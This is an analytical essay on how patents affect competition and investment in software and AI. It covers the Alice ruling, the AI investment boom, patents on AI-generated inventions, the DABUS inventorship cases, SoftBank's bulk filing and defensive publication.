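Patents can both hinder and protect a small company. *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry* (2011), by Iain Cockburn and Megan MacGarvie, measured both effects across 27 kinds of software product between 1990 and 2004. A 10% increase in the number of patents relevant to a market was associated with 3% to 8% less entry by new companies. But companies with their own relevant patent applications were more likely to enter. Both effects were larger for companies without experience in other software markets. The study accounted for demand and the number of existing competitors, but patents were not distributed across markets at random, so some unmeasured feature of the markets could explain part of the pattern.

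The Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* ruling, which made many software patents easier to invalidate, was a more sudden change. In *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (2022), Acikalin, Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips used machine learning to estimate which companies' patents were most exposed to the ruling, then followed those companies.

Exposed companies of all sizes applied for fewer patents. The large ones had higher sales and market values and faced fewer lawsuits. The small ones faced more competition, including from companies that moved into their markets, and their profits and market values fell. This is good evidence that weaker patents can help large companies at the expense of small ones.

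Yet the small companies responded by spending more on research and having more employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Tougher competition may have forced them to improve their products. So the ruling seems to have made them poorer without reducing their research, at least among those that survived.

Cloud computing and online advertising were growing quickly in the same years and favoured large software companies anyway. Comparing exposed companies with less exposed ones removes some, but probably not all, of this problem. The study also mostly covers publicly listed companies, and even the small ones are much larger than a typical start-up.

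These results are compatible with those of Galasso and Schankerman, who found that small companies gained when courts invalidated large companies' patents. *Alice* weakened everyone's patents, including those that small companies relied on to keep large ones out of their markets. A policy that limited only the largest companies' patents might avoid harming small ones, though large companies could respond by moving their patents to separate firms.

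*Alice* also affected inventors more than its supporters had hoped. In *Does Alice Target Patent Trolls?* (2021), Mark Lemley and Samantha Zyontz examined the court decisions that followed the ruling and found that individual inventors and the companies they had started were more likely to lose their patents than patent assertion entities were.

David Taylor surveyed 475 venture capital and private equity investors for *Patent Eligibility and Investment* (2020), and most said they would be less likely to invest in a company that couldn't get patents. The stated effect was much stronger for drugs and medical devices than for software. Such surveys are weak evidence, because investors who care about patents have more reason to reply, and they can say they would invest less without having to act on it.

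### The argument from the AI investment boom

Investment in AI has grown greatly even though nobody can be sure which AI patents would survive in court. Calvin and Leung thought in 2020 that this growth suggested innovation in AI didn't depend on patents. Their argument looks much stronger now, because spending is much higher and OpenAI and Anthropic have become leading AI developers with hardly any patents.

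The boom refutes the claim that nobody would pay for AI research without reliable patents. Defenders of patents can still claim, more modestly, that some worthwhile research doesn't happen without them. Total spending can't test this, because it doesn't include projects that nobody started. If two start-ups gave up on a cheaper way to run models because Google could have copied it, the industry could still have spent a record amount that year.

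The US patent office was also granting tens of thousands of AI patents a year during the boom, and even an uncertain patent can be worth something to an investor. Much of the money has gone to makers of chips and other equipment, who hold many patents.

Even if patents contributed little, secrecy or scale may have kept rivals out instead. Or investors may be paying for a chance to dominate the market later.

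The last possibility matters most for the dispute over capture. Suppose a company can develop a new model for $10 billion. Its future profits would be worth $8 billion if it had several equal rivals and $50 billion if it dominated the market. With a 10% chance of dominating, the expected value is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 50 = $12.2 billion, so the company would invest without a patent. If the government prevented any company from dominating, the expected value would be $8 billion and the company would not invest. In this example, the company can do without a patent only because it might gain the kind of monopoly that supporters of open competition want to prevent.

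The explanations lead to different predictions.

| If investors rely on | Investment without patents should be strongest in | It should fall after |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Training methods and other work that customers never see | Leaks, departures of key staff and distillation |
| Scale | Projects that only a few companies can afford | A large drop in the cost of computing power |
| Expected market power | Markets that one or two companies could dominate | Tougher competition law, or signs that rivals catch up quickly |
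| A short head start | Fast-moving products of all kinds, including those of small companies | Faster copying |

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model suggested that a cheaper rival could come close to the American leaders. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, but the largest American technology companies went on to raise their spending. They would have had less reason to do so if they had been counting on a frontier model with no close rivals. This was only a partial test of their motives, because they may have expected to regain their lead, or to earn their money from renting out computers whoever made the best model.

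A better comparison would apply the examiner method to start-ups seeking their first AI patent, sorted by how easily a competitor could copy their product. A hidden training method would be hard to copy, for example, while a chip or a visible feature of an app would be easier. If companies have been relying on secrecy instead of patents, getting a lenient examiner should increase funding much more for those with easily copied products. If patents don't matter in AI, it should make little difference for either group.

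The researchers could test the importance of scale by dividing the start-ups again, according to whether a large technology company backed them. A patent should help those without such a backer more. Expected market power is harder to isolate, but researchers could look at how funding changes after a court or regulator blocks a merger, because a blocked merger affects a company's chances of dominating but not its patents.

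The *Recentive* and *Desjardins* decisions of 2025 could also help show whether patents affect investment. If patents do, American investment should have shifted somewhat from start-ups that apply ordinary machine learning to new tasks towards those with better training methods, compared with investment in Europe, where neither decision applies. But most applications filed after *Desjardins* won't be public until the spring of 2027 at the earliest, and AI has changed so much since 2025 that investors have had many other reasons to move their money.

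### From genes and telephones to frontier models

Of the fields Galasso and Schankerman studied, computers are the closest to AI, since both combine many techniques and have scattered patent ownership. The four largest owners hold about 9% of generative AI patent families. In the fields in their study, the top four held 6.7% on average, though the two figures count patents differently.

But a patent blocks people only if the owner enforces it or they fear that the owner will. Google's restraint in enforcing its transformer patent and SAIL's shared licence both reduce that risk. The court study therefore applies best to small companies outside such arrangements whose products come close to infringing a large company's patents. Repeating the study for AI would also require a measure other than patent citations, because much follow-on work in AI appears in papers and unpatented open-weight models.

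Celera's contracts were more like the terms of use for a closed AI model, which also restrict what customers may build, than like a patent. Williams's study is therefore better evidence about closed models than about AI patents, and it is a reason to worry about closed models, since even a year's restriction had lasting effects. Open-weight developers now fill the role of the public genome project and match the leaders within months, which may limit the harm. But no law or agreement requires them to continue, whereas everyone knew in 2001 that Celera's data would soon be free.

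The AT&T case suggests that free access to patents helps newcomers only if they can get everything else they need. A company that uses AI to read medical scans may be able to, but one that wants to train a frontier model would still need the computing power, much as the makers of telephone equipment still needed customers.

Start-ups gained from a first patent because investors knew little about them. Anthropic doesn't have that problem, since any investor can try its models and look at its revenue. The finding is more relevant to a new company with a better chip or a cheaper way to run a model. It may also apply to companies that adapt existing models to a profession such as dentistry, if their patents are eligible under *Recentive*.

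AI also moves faster than the technologies in these studies. Galasso and Schankerman found no effect in the first two years after a court struck down a patent, and they counted citations over five years. In AI, several generations of models can appear in two years. A patent could delay a start-up for six months at a critical moment and barely change a five-year citation count, or it could become irrelevant before a judge ruled on it.

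## Patents on what AI invents

A company could gain power by patenting what its AI invents, even if it owned no patents on AI itself. Its AI might find new drugs, battery materials and chip designs faster than anyone else's. For this to work, the company would need a better model than its rivals could use, and the model would have to make inventing cheap. The company would also have to file patents in bulk, and those patents would have to give it real control in many industries.

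### A short lead and a long patent

Open-weight models trail the best public models by only about three months, so a lead in the market for AI services soon disappears. But even a short lead can determine who holds a patent for up to 20 years, because nearly every country grants the patent to whoever applies first.

Suppose a new generation of models puts 1,000 inventions within reach, and one company would need a year to find them all. A company with a three-month lead finds 250 before anyone else starts. If it splits the other 750 evenly with one rival, it gets 625 patents in total. With nine rivals, it gets 325. But if it could search the whole field in three months, it would get all 1,000, however many rivals it had.

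AI developers make money by selling access to their models, which gives them a reason not to keep the best ones to themselves. OpenAI's terms, for example, give customers whatever rights OpenAI has in a model's output, so a drug company can patent what it finds using OpenAI's models. A developer that wanted those patents for itself would have to give up some sales.

### From a cheap idea to a valid patent

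An AI can propose an invention long before anyone knows whether it works. US patent applicants may include examples that nobody has carried out, but a bare guess isn't enough to support a patent. In 2009, when doctors were already prescribing galantamine for Alzheimer's disease, the Federal Circuit invalidated a patent on that use because the inventor had suggested it without any test results.

Many of AI's proposals may also be useless. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

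The cost of filing discourages weak patent applications, but AI may reduce this effect. A large company pays the US patent office about $2,000 in basic fees for each application, and a lawyer might charge another $10,000 to write it. Suppose one speculative patent in 1,000 turns out to be worth $5 million, so each is worth $5,000 on average. The company would lose money filing them at $12,000 each, but would make money at $2,000 each if AI wrote them. Filing in many countries would still be expensive.

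Mass filing could overwhelm patent examiners. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, recall the many applications on DNA fragments in the 1990s, which the US patent office thought would take one examiner more than 90 years to review. Applicants in the US already waited an average of 20.3 months for a first response in 2023, compared with 9.5 months in Japan, according to the Japan Patent Office's *特許庁の最近の取組について* (2025) ("Recent initiatives of the Japan Patent Office").

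A longer wait would delay the company's patents, but it could also help the company, because a start-up that can't tell which of 10,000 pending applications will succeed may avoid the whole field.

Patent offices can use AI too. The *GENIAC PRIZE* (2026), run by the Japanese government agency NEDO, offers 100 million yen for the best generative AI for official reviews such as patent examination. De Rassenfosse and his colleagues doubt that patent offices will have tools as good as those of the most advanced applicants, and expect a person will still have to take part in each decision.

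### When everyone has AI

The obviousness test could stop more of these patents than fees or delays would. De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect examiners will eventually have to assume that a person of ordinary skill uses AI. An AI can search every field at once, so examiners might combine earlier work from distant fields more freely than they can now. The law professor Ryan Abbott has argued that the standard could rise until everything is obvious. A higher standard would make patents harder to get even for people who invent without AI.

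But a higher standard could increase the leader's share of the patents that remain. Suppose public models can find 900 of the 1,000 inventions, while the leader's private model can find them all. If examiners reject everything a public model could have found, only the other 100 inventions are still patentable, and the leader can patent all of them without competition, though it would own far fewer patents than before.

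The standard would also be hard to apply. An examiner would have to decide what an ordinary AI could have invented on the filing date, perhaps two years and several generations of models earlier.

Even valid patents might give the company less control than it hoped, because AI that makes inventing easier also makes it easier to find a way around a patent. A patent on one battery material loses much of its value if a rival's AI can find ten substitutes in a week. Broad claims would prevent this, but they are harder to obtain and defend.

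Patents would give the AI developer more power where there is no good substitute for the invention, as with some drugs. A drug maker couldn't threaten to countersue over the developer's own drugs, because the developer wouldn't sell any. But the developer would need a partner with laboratories, factories and experience of clinical trials, and the partner would want a share of the profits.

### Inventing and developing

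De Rassenfosse and his colleagues ask whether AI inventions should get patents. They imagine a machine that invents by itself at no cost. The usual argument for patents, that inventors need a reward, looks weak in this case because a machine doesn't need one. Somebody still has to pay for the machine, though, and might not build it if everyone could use its inventions for free. On the other hand, a patent on every invention could pay the owner far more than the machine cost.

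They leave this question open. The argument for a reward looks weaker now than in 2023, because companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on general AI models that they can also sell for writing, programming and customer service. It is still a good argument when applied to a specialised machine that only designs drugs.

They find a stronger reason for patents in the cost of turning an invention into a product. Suppose an AI designs a promising drug at no cost, but testing it costs $300 million and has a 20% chance of success. A successful drug would have to earn $1.5 billion for its developer to break even on average. No company would pay for the tests if anyone could copy the drug afterward.

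As evidence, they cite a US government report on inventions from federally funded research. Around 1980, companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25% to 30% of the patents that agencies had let companies keep. In 1996, the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out that contractors could have kept many of the government's patents but hadn't wanted them, so those inventions were probably less valuable to begin with.

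Patents could also help the owners of inventing machines find companies that can make the products. This matters more if AI leads companies to specialise more, some in inventing and others in manufacturing. De Rassenfosse and his colleagues conclude that there is an "uneasy case" for allowing the patents.

They also warn that the owners of inventing machines could build up huge patent portfolios. Rivals would have less reason to develop products, and patent thickets would grow. Patent assertion entities might find it cheaper to collect patents to sue with. After a certain point, the machines' inventions would be worth very little, and owners would patent them only to strengthen their portfolios.

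One proposed remedy is a fee that rises with the size of the portfolio. For example, a patent office could charge $2,000 for each application plus $2 for every application the company had already filed that year. A start-up with ten applications would pay $20,090. A company with 10,000 would pay about $120 million, compared with $20 million under a flat $2,000 fee. It might try to avoid the increase by dividing its applications among subsidiaries.

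They also suggest that patent offices could certify a machine as a reliable inventor and approve its inventions quickly. In return, the patents could expire sooner, or the owner might have to license them on fair terms. An owner who wanted a full patent could still choose ordinary examination. But the shorter term could breach TRIPS. They oppose separate rules for all AI inventions, partly because applicants would hide the AI's role. When the US office began giving business-method patents an extra review in 2000, applicants rewrote their applications to avoid it.

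### Who counts as the inventor

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether an AI can be an inventor by naming his system DABUS as the inventor in patent applications around the world. He said that it had devised a food container and a flashing emergency light on its own. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023.

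An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court overruled him the next year. Goto and Maeda (2024), in *AIにより出力された技術情報と「発明」* ("Technical information output by AI and 'inventions'"), report that a Tokyo court also ruled against Thaler in May 2024. South Africa granted him a patent, but its patent office did not check whether inventions were new or obvious.

These cases were about an AI that supposedly worked alone. In November 2025 the US patent office issued guidance on people who invent with AI. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same test as for other inventions. The inventor must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The office withdrew its February 2024 guidance, which required a person to have made a significant contribution, because that test was meant for deciding between human co-inventors.

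The test in the new guidance can be hard to pass. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model designs a new one. The chemist had no particular molecule in mind until the model produced it, so may not count as its inventor. Testing the molecule might not make the chemist an inventor either. In a 1994 case about the AIDS drug AZT, the Federal Circuit held that government scientists who had tested a drug company's idea were not co-inventors on most of the patents, because the company already had the idea. The chemist would have a better claim after redesigning part of the molecule.

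The patent office seldom investigates who made an invention, because it presumes that the people named on the application did. But if a company sues for infringement, the defendant can demand its records, including what its scientists typed into the model. The company may lose the patent in court if those records show that the named people weren't the inventors.

Germany's highest civil court came close to requiring only that a patent application name a person as the inventor. In 2024 it allowed an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

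Even a strict rule would do little to stop a large company from getting many patents, because it can hire more scientists. Suppose each scientist costs $500,000 a year and can make a real contribution to 100 AI-assisted inventions in that time. A company that wants 10,000 patents a year would need 100 scientists, who would cost $50 million, or about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. A start-up with five scientists could patent only 500 inventions a year.

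Inventions without a human inventor might still not become free for everyone to use, because a company could keep them secret, at least when rivals couldn't work them out from the product. Japanese companies disagree about whether inventions without a human inventor deserve patents, according to Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2026) ("Research report on the protection of AI inventions"), a study for the Japan Patent Office.

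### SoftBank's idea contests

A company can file patents in bulk quickly. SoftBank, which tops WIPO's ranking of generative AI patent owners, filed nearly all of its generative AI patents in 2023. It gathered ideas for patents through employee contests. Son (2023) reports in *CEO Message* that the first contest, in May and June 2023, drew about 52,000 suggestions in ten days.

At SoftBank's *第38回定時株主総会* (2024) ("38th annual shareholders' meeting"), the company reported that six contests had drawn more than 160,000 entries and that it had filed over 10,000 patent applications. Each contest's first prize was 10 million yen, and one salesman won twice in a row. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, boasted that Toyota, which he thought had been Japan's largest applicant, filed only about 6,000 a year. SoftBank's *AI Agents Will Create True Value as “Digital Labor”* (2025) reports more than 210,000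 entries across nine contests.

AI probably helped SoftBank produce its 10,000 patent applications, but the evidence is indirect. The company gave all of its roughly 20,000 employees access to an in-house AI chat service on May 29, 2023, around the time of the first contest (SoftBank, 2023). Son wrote that he used GPT-4 every day and had come up with about 630 inventions in eight months. In *Masayoshi Son's inventor complex*, Dunn quotes him calling himself a "heavy user" of ChatGPT. Son told shareholders that the applications had taken half a year, which works out to nearly 80 every working day. It would be hard to write so many without automation, but he didn't explain how the company did it.

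SoftBank's (2025) rules for a later student contest show how easily a company can satisfy the inventorship requirement. Students could consult generative AI but not submit its output unchanged. They transferred their rights to SoftBank and agreed that it could name them as inventors on patent applications they would not review. SoftBank could add more examples of the invention. If it licensed or sold a patent, the student would receive a third of the profit.

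SoftBank's many patent applications have not yet given it any obvious control over AI, and Son expected most of his ideas to be "duds". Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026) counts 10,600 published SoftBank applications in Japan in 2025, up from 252 in 2023. About 88% of the recent ones are in a category for business and administrative uses of computers, where competitors can often find another way to do the same job.

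The number of applications SoftBank pays to have examined will show how many it values. Filing a patent application in Japan costs 14,000 yen. The applicant then has three years to request an examination, which costs 178,000 yen for an application with ten claims. Filing 10,000 such applications costs 140 million yen, but having them all examined would cost nearly 1.8 billion. SoftBank has until 2026 to request examinations for the applications it filed in 2023.

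SoftBank filed all these applications without having a better model than its rivals, since anyone could pay to use GPT-4. A company with a much stronger private model could file just as many, and more of its inventions might be worth patenting.

### Publishing to block patents

Even an application that SoftBank abandons can stop others from patenting the same idea, because it counts as earlier work once it is published. Companies sometimes publish inventions for this purpose, a practice called defensive publication. IBM did so for decades in its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*. AI could allow this on a much larger scale, and a project called All Prior Art already publishes computer-generated ideas to try to block patents.

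In the United States, blocking a patent can take less evidence than getting one. In *Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that an earlier publication can defeat a patent on a treatment even if it contains no proof that the treatment works. A skilled reader must still be able to carry out the invention from the publication. Randomly combined text would usually fail this test, but a list of molecules with instructions for making them might pass. In the Mitsubishi UFJ study, no company or expert wanted to disregard earlier work just because an AI had generated it.

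Defensive publication would be less effective against a company with a better private model, because the publisher has to find the invention before the company applies for a patent. Large companies can also use it to stop a start-up from patenting its next improvement, by publishing many variations on the start-up's technology.

It could also prevent useful drugs from reaching patients. If someone publishes a molecule before anyone patents it, a drug company may have no reason to pay for the trials. Governments can solve this by protecting whoever runs the trials from competition. The United States already gives makers of new drugs a period without generic competition, usually five years for conventional drugs and 12 for biological ones, whether or not they have a patent. De Rassenfosse and his colleagues suggest auctioning exclusive rights to develop inventions that are already public.

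### What AI developers do with their discoveries

Google DeepMind shares its discoveries less freely than it used to. In 2021 it published the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and it later put more than 200 million predictions online for free. In 2024 it announced AlphaFold 3 without the code, then released the code six months later for non-commercial use only. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses this technology in its work with Eli Lilly and Novartis to design drugs, a business that depends heavily on patents. Insilico Medicine, a smaller company that used AI to design a drug for a lung disease, has patented its work.

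Anthropic published its attack on the HAWK signature scheme, but both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their later codebreaking methods for security reasons. Neither company seems to be filing large numbers of patent applications on its models' inventions. But any applications they have filed since June 2025 may still be unpublished, so a recent change of policy might not be visible yet.

OpenAI could also profit from patents that it doesn't own. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that licensing and agreements based on intellectual property could give the company a share of the value its models create in fields such as drug discovery. If customers agreed to such terms, OpenAI could collect income from thousands of their patents while still appearing in patent rankings as a minor owner.
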